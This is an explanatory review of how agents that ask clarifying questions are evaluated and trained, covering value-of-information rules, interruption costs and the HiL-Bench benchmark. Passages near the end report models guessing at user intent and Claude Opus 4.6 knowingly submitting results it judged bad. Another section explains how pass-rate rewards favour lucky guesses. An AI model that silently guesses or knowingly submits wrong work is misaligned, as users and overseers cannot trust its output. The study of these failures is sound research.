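# Human-in-the-loop evaluation and post-training of agents that ask clarifying questions

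## Clarifying questions and the two roles people play

A clarifying question is one that an AI agent asks its user to get information it needs for a task. An interactive agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a file editor or a database, and can exchange messages with the user as it works. People often give these agents underspecified requests, in which information the agent needs is missing, vague or contradictory. The agent must then either interrupt the user with a question or act on a guess. To measure or improve that choice, developers need people to play two roles, answering the agent's questions and judging whether the agent was right to ask them. Human-in-the-loop evaluation covers tests in which people play either role. Post-training comes after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and in it developers use examples, judgements or rewards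 to change how the model behaves.

### A parser with no fallback value

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, give an example from a test they built at Scale AI. A coding agent has to write a parser, which is code that turns text into structured data. The parser must return a fallback value when it fails, but the specification doesn't say what that value is. It could be an empty string, a zero, a null marker or something specific to the program. If another part of the program treats an empty string as a genuine record, an agent that picks the empty string will deliver code that runs and looks finished but silently stores false records.

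The agent can search the files before asking a question, which requires little of the user except waiting. If every other parser in the project returns null, this one probably should too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of a widely used coding test, distinguishes ambiguity that nearby code and project conventions can resolve from true underspecification, which no amount of reading can resolve.

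If the files don't contain the answer, the agent can ask the user. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and its competitors Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. Elfeki and colleagues report that agents rarely use these features at the right time.

The agent can also guess, which is sometimes sensible. An experienced developer will assume that a program should retry a failed connection three times, or that a web server should listen on port 8080, so Elfeki and colleagues kept such defaults out of their test. Guessing makes less sense for the fallback value, because several values are plausible and the project gives no reason to prefer one. An agent under-asks when it guesses even though a question was worth the user's effort, and over-asks when its questions are not worth that effort. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the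 guess is to be right, how much damage a wrong guess does, and how much trouble the question causes.

### The user and the rater

In the parser task, the user is the developer who wrote the specification. If the agent asks, the user replies with the fallback value. The rater is a person who judges the agent's behaviour, either to score it in an evaluation or to produce training data.

One person can be both user and rater, as when a developer answers the question and then presses a thumbs-up button. The organisers of ClariQ, a 2020 competition for dialogue systems, deliberately combined the roles. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) describes a stage in which people talk to the competing systems and also rate each reply for relevance and naturalness. This is appealing because the person with the need is the one who knows whether a reply met it. Other researchers separate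 the roles. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, hired ten experts in Unix administration to judge clarifying questions about forum posts that strangers had written.

The user and a separate rater have different interests, mainly because only the user has to answer the agent's questions. For each one, the user has to stop, read it, work out what the agent means and type a reply, while a rater who reads the session afterwards sees one extra line of text.

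A rater may also work from a rubric that the user would reject. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores chat assistants on several behaviours, including asking clarifying questions. Each test query lacks crucial information, the score starts at ten, and an assistant loses four points if its questions miss the most critical unknown. Language models score the responses, and 468 people rated a subset for comparison. The rubric marks down an assistant that makes assumptions and gives the most useful single reply it can, though Sturgeon and colleagues concede that an experienced user who knows the query is ambiguous may prefer such a reply to a delay.

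Even without a rubric, two people in the same conversation can disagree about how much understanding is enough. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), a chapter on how people establish that they have understood each other, gives the example of a father teaching his five-year-old son a game. The son thinks he has understood an instruction, but the father has serious doubts and keeps testing him. Similarly, in the parser example, a developer who has known the fallback value for years may find the question tiresome, while a rater with a list of everything the specification leaves out may give it full credit. Their ratings measure different things, so neither is wrong, and averaging them would hide the difference.

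### How judgements enter training

Developers have several ways of turning such judgements into changes in a model.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good sessions written by people or another model, which makes the same responses more probable in similar situations. For the parser, a good session might show an agent that searches the files for the fallback value, doesn't find it and asks for it.

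Preference training uses pairs of responses instead of single examples. A rater marks the better response in each pair, and training makes the model favour responses like it. With the parser, the rater may have to compare a question with code that looks complete. A rater who doesn't know the fallback value can't tell that the code is wrong.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the actions it took in high-reward attempts. The reward can come from a person's rating, from a second model that predicts such ratings, or from an automatic check such as software tests.

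A simulated user is a language model or script that plays the user's part. It provides the missing fallback value when the agent asks for it, so developers can run thousands of sessions without needing a volunteer for each one. Whoever sets up the simulation still has to decide how much a good question should count.

Elfeki and colleagues argue that current training optimises for completed tasks and for preferences, and that neither objective penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. This is slightly too strong, because if an agent invents a wrong fallback value, it can fail a test or a well-informed rater can spot the error. But the penalty is only for the wrong result, so an agent isn't penalised for inventing a value that happens to be right.

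### Why a lucky guess scores as well as a question

SWE-bench, a well-known family of coding benchmarks, shows how this happens. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task comes from a resolved issue in an open-source project. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but never sees the tests used to check its change. It passes only if every test succeeds.

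Suppose the parser task is evaluated with that procedure, and the hidden test expects null. An agent that guesses null passes. An agent that asks the user, learns that the value is null and writes the same line of code also passes, and any score that depends only on the program must be the same for both. A third agent guesses an empty string and fails, and its failure looks the same as that of an agent that cannot write a parser at all.

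The second agent cannot exist in the standard version of these tests, because nobody is there to answer its questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines how scoring affects guessing on factual questions. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model whose guess is right with probability *p* averages *p* points by guessing and 0 by admitting that it does not know, so guessing is the better policy whenever *p* is above zero. The paper's review of influential benchmarks includes SWE-bench.

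Unlike "I don't know", a clarifying question can lead to a correct answer. In 100 parser tasks where a guess is right a quarter of the time, guessing passes about 25. Stopping to ask passes none if no user is present, but all 100 if a user always answers correctly and the agent can otherwise do the work. Asking can therefore raise a plain pass rate, provided that the test includes someone to ask. But the pass rate still counts lucky guesses the same as informed answers, and using it as the reward in reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to guess again after each lucky pass. It also doesn't measure the burden on the user, so an agent that asks the developer fifty questions before writing null gets the same credit as any other agent that passes.

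Ordinary benchmarks contain many accidental gaps like the missing fallback value. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so correct solutions that use another name fail. Another requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 supplied it partly from memory, since its reasoning showed that it had information from the software's release notes.

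The successor test, SWE-Bench Pro, has similar problems. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, some because the hidden tests enforce requirements that the prompt omits and no one could reasonably infer. OpenAI explains that the tasks derive from issues and code changes that people wrote for each other, often over long exchanges between a project's maintainers and its contributors. The benchmark keeps the opening request and the final tests but drops much of the conversation in between, where a contributor would have asked about unclear requirements.

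OpenAI treats these gaps as defects, which is reasonable for a test of coding ability. Researchers who study clarification deliberately add gaps and someone who can fill them. *SWE-Clar* (2026) lets a coding agent question a simulated client before it builds the software, and scores the clarification separately from the finished program. *ClarEval* (2026) rewrites clear coding problems into ambiguous ones for the same purpose. But it instructs the agent to ask when details are missing rather than guess, so a good score is weaker evidence that the agent would ask unprompted.

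### From conversation research to competitions

Psychologists studied clarification between people long before researchers evaluated coding agents on it. Clark and Brennan call the underlying process grounding, in which the partners in a conversation work to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. In one of their recorded exchanges, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and he says "yeah" before she answers no. According to Clark and Brennan, Alan has not succeeded in asking his question until that side exchange is over.

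They also explain why people make incomplete requests. Speakers try to keep down the total work that both partners do, and offering an imperfect utterance and letting the other person help is often less work than composing a perfect one. A developer who leaves out the fallback value is therefore not necessarily careless, since foreseeing every gap in a specification may take more effort than answering one question about it. The balance depends on the medium, because changing speakers is easy face to face but takes considerably more effort when people type, as users of coding agents mostly do.

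Rao and Daumé treated choosing a clarifying question as a machine-learning problem. They collected 77,097 posts from three technical StackExchange forums, each with a clarifying question from a reader and the author's answer. For a new post, their system gathers ten candidate questions from similar posts and ranks them by the expected value of their answers, meaning how much the likely answers would improve the post. In their running example, someone asks for help with settings on Ubuntu, an operating system. It is useful to ask which version they have, but knowing the make of their wifi card would not help. Asking whether they run one exact version and kernel is too specific, because the helper would learn little from a "no".

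Two experts judged each of 500 of these posts, and their agreement on the single best question was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement on whether a question was valid was higher, at 0.58, and it reached 0.87 when one expert's best question only had to be valid in the other's judgment. So there was usually more than one decent question, and a test that accepts only one would penalize good alternatives.

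ClariQ moved the problem to general conversation and split it into when to ask and what to ask. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset, which was built from 298 search topics. Annotators scored each request from 1 (little or no need for clarification) to 4 (highly ambiguous), with a kappa of 0.78. Crowd workers wrote clarifying questions, and other workers answered them while pretending to want something the researchers had assigned. One worker, asked about the location of Fickle Creek Farm, replied that they wanted to know where to buy its products. The workers who stood in for users could answer consistently, but they had no stake in getting the information, and the questions didn't interrupt any work of their own.

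ClariQ's automatic scoring added the chosen question and its answer to the original request and measured how much this helped a search engine find relevant documents. For the later stage with live users, Aliannejadi and colleagues told entrants to balance the risk of asking too many questions against the risk of giving irrelevant answers. They had people rate naturalness separately because a system could otherwise treat the user's need as a guessing game. In their example, a user mentions the Zurich zoo, and the system asks about opening hours and then whether the user wants to know how many elephants it has. The second question correctly guesses what the user wants, but it is an odd thing to ask.

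In the IGLU competitions of 2021 and 2022, an Architect who knows the target structure instructs a Builder, who places coloured blocks in a Minecraft-like world. Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, considered the ability to ask for clarification when needed part of being an interactive agent. But the first competition tested only a Builder that could not ask questions, because the organisers postponed the interactive Builder due to its difficulty.

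*IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the previous year's language task around ClariQ's two problems and planned a final evaluation with people. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) later released the data. The main set has 8,136 instructions, of which annotators marked 1,056 (13%) as unclear. Most of their questions were about the colour or number of blocks, the direction to build in, or which blocks to change. When three annotators reviewed 100 of the instructions, their agreement on which ones were ambiguous was only "fair". ClariQ's annotators agreed much more, perhaps because a one-word search topic such as "worm" is more plainly ambiguous than an eighteen-word building instruction.

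That disagreement was a problem for IGLU's automatic scoring. The organisers graded an agent's question by how closely its wording and meaning resembled a question that a human annotator had written for the same instruction. But Mohanty and colleagues found that different annotators noticed different gaps in the same instruction, so an agent that asked a sensible question about a block's colour could score badly because the annotator had asked about its direction.

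## Weighing what a question is worth against what it costs the user

Decision theory offers a way to judge a question without comparing it to an annotator's question, which IGLU's scoring requires. A question is worth however much its answer is expected to improve what the agent does next, an amount called the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask during long tasks, traces the idea to work by D. V. Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. Rao and Daumé used a version of it to rank questions on technical forums. The value of information also gives an agent a rule for when to stop asking.

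### Deriving the rule

In the parser example, suppose the agent has searched the files and found only two plausible fallback values, null and an empty string. It believes the probability is 0.7 that the developer wants null and 0.3 that they want an empty string. Suppose also that a correct parser is worth 10 points and a wrong one 0.

The expected utility of an action is its average value across the possible intents, weighted by how probable each intent is. Writing null earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points on average, and writing the empty string earns 3. An agent that had to act now should write null, so acting now is worth 7 points.

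To value the question, the agent considers each answer it might hear. If the developer says "null", the agent will write null and earn 10 points. If the developer says "empty string", it will write that and also earn 10. Asking therefore earns 10 points either way, and the question is worth 10 − 7 = 3.

The last step is to subtract the question cost, which is the user's time, effort and interruption measured in the same points. Rater pay is a separate budget. The agent should ask only if the result is positive. At a cost of 1 it asks, and at a cost of 4 it writes null and carries on.

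In general notation, *b*(θ) is the probability of intent θ, and *U*(θ, *a*) is the value of action *a* when θ is what the user wants. The value of acting now is that of the best available action:

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) · *U*(θ, *a*)

For a question *q*, let *p*(*y*) be the probability of hearing answer *y*, and *b*ᵧ the agent's beliefs after hearing it. Then

VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) · *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*)

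and the agent asks if VoI(*q*) − *c* is above zero, where *c* is the question cost. If several questions pass, it picks the one with the most left over.

Small changes to the parser example move the result a long way:

| Change to the example | Acting now | After asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| A correct parser is worth only 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| The agent is 95% sure of null | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
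| A wrong parser costs 20 points | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| The user supplies the fact 60% of the time | 7 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| The user always answers, but is right 80% of the time | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| The user always answers, but is right 70% of the time | 7 | 7 | 0 |

In the 60% case, the developer answers correctly 60% of the time and otherwise admits to not knowing. The agent then falls back on null, so the expected value of asking is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. In the last row, the developer always answers but is right only 70% of the time. If the developer says "empty string", the answer is as likely to be correct (0.3 × 0.7) as it is to be a misremembered null (0.7 × 0.3). The two values are then equally likely, so the agent does no better than it would without asking.

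The value of a question can't fall below zero if the agent's beliefs are sound and asking removes none of its options, because the agent can ignore the answer. The value is exactly zero if every answer leads to the same action. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns this idea into a test in which a solver computes how much worse the agent's plan could turn out if a hidden fact stays unknown.

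### Simpler rules

The simplest alternative is to ask a fixed number of questions every time. The user then has to answer as many questions about a fully specified parser as about one whose specification has four gaps.

A confidence threshold is more flexible. The agent keeps asking until its confidence in its best guess reaches some level, say 0.9. However, the right level depends on the stakes and the question cost. If a correct action is worth *S* points, a wrong one 0, and the agent's best guess has probability *p* of being correct, a question that settles the matter is worth *S* × (1 − *p*). With a question cost of *c*, the agent should therefore ask when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*S*. If *c* is 0.5 and *S* is 10, the right threshold is 0.95. If *S* is 1 instead, the threshold is 0.5, so the agent should act on any guess that is more likely right than wrong. A fixed threshold is right for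 only one ratio of question cost to stakes, so a developer who tunes it on one kind of task has to tune it again for the next.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a calendar assistant at Microsoft that used thresholds derived from utilities to decide when to ask and when to act. LookOut read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Asking is usually less of a nuisance than an unwanted appointment, but it's slower than doing what the user wanted without asking. LookOut therefore had two thresholds and asked only when the probability fell between them. The thresholds depended on the situation. For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so the assistant needs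 a higher probability before acting. Users could set the utilities themselves or adjust the thresholds directly.

Another common approach is to pick the question with the highest information gain, the one expected to remove the most uncertainty. Some researchers also use information gain as a training reward. But the uncertainty a question removes can be irrelevant to the task. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of eight teams will maintain the parser. Asking would remove three bits of uncertainty, while asking about the fallback value would remove only about 0.9. But the code is the same whichever team maintains it, so asking about the team is worth nothing, while asking about the fallback value is worth 3 points.

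*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares REVOIR, a system that estimates the value of information, with a variant that maximises information gain instead. On ambiguous factual questions, with simulated users, the variant and an uncertainty threshold came close to REVOIR's accuracy. With GPT-5.4-mini, though, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions, so REVOIR reduced the user's effort much more than it improved the answers.

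Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether a model would make the trade-off without explicit calculation if it reasoned for longer. Above low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its accuracy didn't improve consistently. They infer that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer to a request it might have misread.

### Testing the rule on four tasks

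*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned the rule into a procedure that needs no extra training. At each turn, a language model assigns a probability to every candidate intent and receives or writes a few questions with a closed set of answers, such as yes or no. For each question, it predicts how a user with each intent would reply, then re-estimates its probabilities as if it had heard each reply. The procedure uses these estimates to calculate what each question is worth and subtracts the question's cost. If the highest result is positive, the agent asks that question and repeats the cycle, up to a set limit. Otherwise, it acts.

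Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now well behind the best models, in four domains. In a game of twenty questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point. In medical diagnosis, it had to pick one of 15 conditions for 10 points. In a flight task, it saw five of a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights that user would prefer. In online shopping, it worked from a request with details such as size and colour removed. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking when the model's stated confidence was below a threshold.

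An agent that uses the value of information can ask fewer questions when a mistake matters little and more when it matters a lot. In an animal guessing game, such an agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although its stated confidence was only 55%. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold took 17 questions to reach the same guess. In a medical diagnosis, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent asked 13 questions and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

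Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In their main comparison, which combines the animal and medical tasks and uses GPT-4.1 with a cost of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. The totals work out as ten animal games plus one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20. The method scored higher by asking more questions, about 12 per animal game instead of 8.5, and it identified 76% of the animals instead of 59%. The highest threshold tested was 0.90, and at such a low cost per question, a stricter one might have closed some of the gap.

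An even simpler policy, which always asked 20 questions about the animal and 10 about the illness, did slightly better in the same setting, scoring 14.40. This is expected, because careful selection saves little when the cost per question is near zero. At a cost of 0.05, the same policy fell to 6.00, compared with 9.07 for the method and 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions.

The method had a bigger problem at higher costs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same two tasks, it led by 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05, but at 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28 for a confidence threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. The method asks a question only when it expects the gain to exceed the cost, so with accurate estimates it should do at least as well on average as never asking. It must have overestimated how much its questions would help.

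Dong and colleagues report no human participants. The symptoms at the start of each diagnosis came from real chats between doctors and patients, but those patients weren't there to answer new questions. The results are therefore evidence about whether a model can estimate and compare these quantities when users reply whenever asked and the researchers set the cost of a question.

### Where the estimates go wrong

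The rule depends on how well calibrated the agent's probabilities are. In a well-calibrated agent, about 70% of the guesses given a probability of 0.7 turn out to be right. Dong and colleagues found reasonable calibration on animals and worse calibration on medical diagnosis, where the penalty for mistakes was ten times as large. In the parser example, an agent that is 95% sure of null when the evidence supports only 70% will value the question at 0.5 points instead of 3. If the penalty for asking is 1 point, the agent will not ask and will lose an expected 2 points. An underconfident agent will ask too often.

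Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested a method adapted from Dong and colleagues on eight models handling simulated customer-service and shopping requests. The adapted method didn't reduce the burden on users compared with letting the models ask freely, and the average task score fell from 49.4 to 47.4 out of 100. But it weighed a question's burden on the user against its estimated information gain about the user's needs, so the result may be stronger evidence about information gain than about Dong and colleagues' full rule.

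The agent also can't weigh an intent it hasn't thought of. Dong and colleagues gave their agent the full list of animals and illnesses, but a developer who writes a specification supplies no such list. Suppose there's a 20% chance that the parser should return a special error object, and the agent has considered only null and the empty string. Scaling down its other probabilities to make room leaves null at 0.56, so acting now is worth 5.6 points and the question is worth 4.4, but the agent still values the question at 3. It may also offer the developer a multiple-choice question that omits the right answer.

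REVOIR deals with this by having a language model propose several possible intents from the conversation, score how well each one fits, and revise the set after each message. New intents can be added later, but an intent the model never proposes still gets no weight.

Another weakness is that both systems look only one question ahead. For example, the right fallback value might be null if two other modules use the same data format and an empty string if they don't. If the agent has no idea which format either module uses, learning one format leaves the odds at 50–50, so each question on its own is worth nothing. Learning both would raise the expected score from 5 to 10, but an agent that looks one step ahead will ask neither question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has this limitation. Planning several questions ahead quickly becomes computationally demanding because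 every answer opens another set of possible questions.

The basic rule also treats the agent's action as final, but the user can often look at the result and ask for a change. Suppose the developer is certain to notice a wrong fallback value, and correcting it takes *k* points of effort. Guessing null then earns 10 − 0.3*k* on average, and asking first earns 10 − *c*, so the agent should ask only if *c* is less than 0.3*k*. If a correction takes no more effort than an answer, the agent should guess.

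REVOIR includes this possibility in its calculation. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct a wrong answer, REVOIR running on a small Llama model asked fewer questions, and the total of questions and corrections also fell, while it rose for every other method they tested. This is a good reason to guess when someone can see at a glance that a draft is wrong, but it doesn't apply well to the parser, because the developer may not notice a wrong fallback value until repairing it takes a lot of work.

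### Putting a price on the user's attention

The discussion so far has taken the penalty for asking a question as given. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which they call a first approximation that needs research with users. REVOIR bases its penalty on message length. In its main tests, there is no penalty for messages up to 100 words from the agent or 50 from the user, and the penalty then rises to a full point at twice that length. Neither penalty is based on measurements of how much questions bother users.

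In 2003, Horvitz and Apacible at Microsoft tried to measure a similar cost, that of interrupting someone at work. *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* defines this cost as the amount in dollars that a person would pay to avoid the interruption. Office workers watched videos of themselves at work and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. A statistical model then learned to predict those labels from computer activity, calendars, sound and video. The expected cost of an interruption is the sum of the dollar amounts for the three levels, each weighted by its probability.

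For one of the two people in the main analysis, the model picked the right level 73% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the most common level. For the other, the figures were 64% and 37%. When Horvitz and Apacible applied each person's model to the other, accuracy dropped to 28% and 32%, worse than always choosing the most common level. Using the same question cost for all users is therefore likely to be wrong for many of them.

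The following year, *BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, replaced the videos with a small window that popped up during the day and asked whether the user was busy. Its predictions for four participants were right 70% to 87% of the time. One user priced an interruption at a dollar when busy and nothing when free, so if there is an 80% chance that this user is busy, a question costs an expected 80 cents. If the parser is worth $10, the answer is worth $3, and the agent should ask straight away. If the parser is worth $1, the answer is worth 30 cents, and the agent should wait until the chance that the user is busy drops below 30%. Participants found the questions BusyBody asked to measure the cost of interruptions somewhat annoying.

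The prices people put on interruptions may not match how much those interruptions disrupt their work. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer activity of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After switching to an email or instant-message alert, people took about 8 to 10 minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left. They then took another 11 to 17 minutes to properly resume what they had been doing. Interviews showed that participants were largely unaware of how long these diversions lasted.

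Not all of that time should be attributed to a one-line question. People used the break to read other messages and visit other programs, and the delays were about as long when they had ignored the alert for several minutes and switched in their own time. Iqbal and Horvitz also found that people returned sooner when the suspended window was still visible, so a question that appears beside the user's work may disrupt them less than one that makes them switch programs. Recovery time also depends on the kind of work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites 10 to 15 minutes for software developers fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes for those working on architecture and security tasks.

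These effects apply to alerts in general, but an agent's questions also differ in how much they burden the user. Zhang and colleagues give each question 1 point for burden, plus up to 1 point if it's hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking, for instance because the user had already answered it. A language model assigns the extra points. To check the scores, two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations and chose the more tiring one. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators chose the one with the higher score 75% of the time, excluding ties. Most of this agreement came from whether the questions were worth asking. The number of words in the questions predicted the annotators' choices only slightly better than chance.

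The number of questions was only a rough guide to how tiring a conversation was, even when the counts differed. Annotators thought the conversation with more questions had the more burdensome questions 91% of the time, but found it more tiring overall only 63% of the time. They were reading transcripts and had no work to return to, so their judgements probably reflect the irritation of a pointless question better than the disruption caused by a good one.

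Zhang and colleagues report the exchange rate between attention and task success at which a user would be indifferent between limiting the agent's questions and letting it ask more, so they don't have to choose a rate themselves. Limiting agents to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% and kept 80% of the improvement from asking. Questions beyond that limit added only 1.8 points out of 100 per unit of attention. A user who would give up more than about 2 points to save a unit of attention should prefer the limit, and one who wants the best result almost regardless of the attention it takes should let the agent keep asking.

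The right limit also depends on the agent. On telecom support requests, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A user who finds GPT-4.1's questions a waste of time might reasonably welcome GPT-6 Astra's.

A penalty for each question still doesn't account for what happens after the user replies. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues found in *Is That Clear?* (2026) that people who have answered clarifying questions check the result less carefully and accept more of its errors. A question that prevents one mistake can therefore make another harder to catch.

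## Tests that withhold information and score the questions

To test whether agents ask questions worth asking, researchers remove facts from a task, list them, and record which ones the agent recovers by asking. The agent can phrase a question in any way, because the scorer checks only whether the question targets a missing fact. The example of the parser with no fallback value comes from HiL-Bench, one of these tests.

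### How HiL-Bench hides its facts

Elfeki and colleagues started with 300 tasks that strong models could already do. Half were programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and half came from BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent answers a plain-language question by writing a SQL database query. Expert annotators then planted three to five gaps, called blockers, in each task, for a total of 1,131.

About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, like the fallback value. One database question includes the phrase "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick." Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. The other 22% are contradictions, as when a user wants statistics about northern California schools but names southern ones.

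Each blocker has to meet seven criteria. It must be realistic, fit the existing task, and prevent the agent from finishing the task correctly. It must have one exact answer. The agent must not be able to find that answer in the files, guess it, or work it out from the answer to another blocker. A timeout in milliseconds can qualify because it has too many possible values to guess.

Independent auditors review each task in five or six rounds. Automated checks then confirm that reference models pass no more than 5% of the time when they can't ask anyone, and that at least one model passes about 90% of the time when it has all the answers. Failures should therefore come from missing information rather than a lack of skill.

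Many blockers become visible only after the agent has started work. If a user asks for "overcrowded" schools, the agent has to search the database to discover that nothing in it defines or records overcrowding. Elfeki and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks and the option to ask, but no access to the databases. It resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases, so an agent can't do well by asking all its questions at the start. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the request itself.

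The agent's instructions tell it to ask a knowledgeable collaborator about anything it can't resolve itself. The collaborator is a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of the task's blockers and the answer to each. If a question targets a blocker, the collaborator returns the stored answer. Otherwise it replies only "irrelevant question". In a comparison with human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, but it rejected about one relevant question in eleven.

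This collaborator is less helpful than most colleagues would be. It gives at most one answer per question, even if the question covers two blockers, and it rejects questions that are too broad. A developer asked "is there anything else I should know about the parser?" might mention the fallback value, but HiL-Bench would probably count the question as irrelevant. These restrictions make the scoring repeatable and stop the agent from collecting every answer with one vague question.

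### What Ask-F1 rewards

HiL-Bench reports the share of tasks passed and a separate score for the questions, Ask-F1. This score combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of blockers that it resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would give 44%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would score 80%.

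An agent that asks one relevant question and then stops has 100% precision and 20% recall, so it scores 33%. It scores more than twice as high as the agent that asks 50 questions, even though it leaves four blockers unresolved instead of one. Both agents would fail the task, because passing requires all five answers.

Ask-F1 also implies a rule for when to ask another question. If each relevant question resolves a different blocker, the formula simplifies to 2*r*/(*n* + *k*), where *r* is the number of blockers resolved, *n* the number of questions asked and *k* the number of blockers in the task. Asking one more question, with probability *p* of resolving a new blocker, changes the expected score to 2(*r* + *p*)/(*n* + *k* + 1). This is an improvement only if *p* is greater than *r*/(*n* + *k*), half the current score. The threshold is therefore 40% for an agent scoring 80% and about 7%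 for one scoring 14.5%.

So the penalty for a question depends on how well the agent has done so far, and not on how busy the user is or how much damage a wrong guess would do, the two quantities that set the threshold in the value-of-information rule. The formula also has a loophole, because a second question about a blocker the agent has already resolved still counts as relevant. The training reward that Elfeki and colleagues derived from Ask-F1 closes this loophole by penalising repeats.

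### How models score

The latest version of the paper compares how four models perform when they are given all the missing facts and when they can only ask for them. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The last three columns describe the questions each model asks when it has that option.

| Model | Passed with all facts | Passed with option to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
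|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
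| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The two GPT models asked too few questions. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged one question per SQL task, although those tasks have about four blockers each. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 questions per SQL task, and nearly two thirds of them were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on SQL, but on programming it averaged 4.7 questions per task, more than the average number of blockers, and still left about two thirds of the blockers unresolved.

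Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models do worse on programming because they guess from the many common engineering patterns they have learned, whereas an undefined business term in a database question is easier to notice. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it directly.

In failed attempts, GPT-5.4 guessed at what users meant. When a user asked for mentorship badges, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it matched "stable economic conditions" to a database column that, according to the documentation, did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned that a task was impossible and submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues infer from this that noticing a gap and acting on it are separate skills, but the evidence is thin. In SQL attempts where the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up, Claude knowingly submitted a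 bad result in 9 of 20 cases when it had nobody to ask and in 8 of 20 when it could ask.

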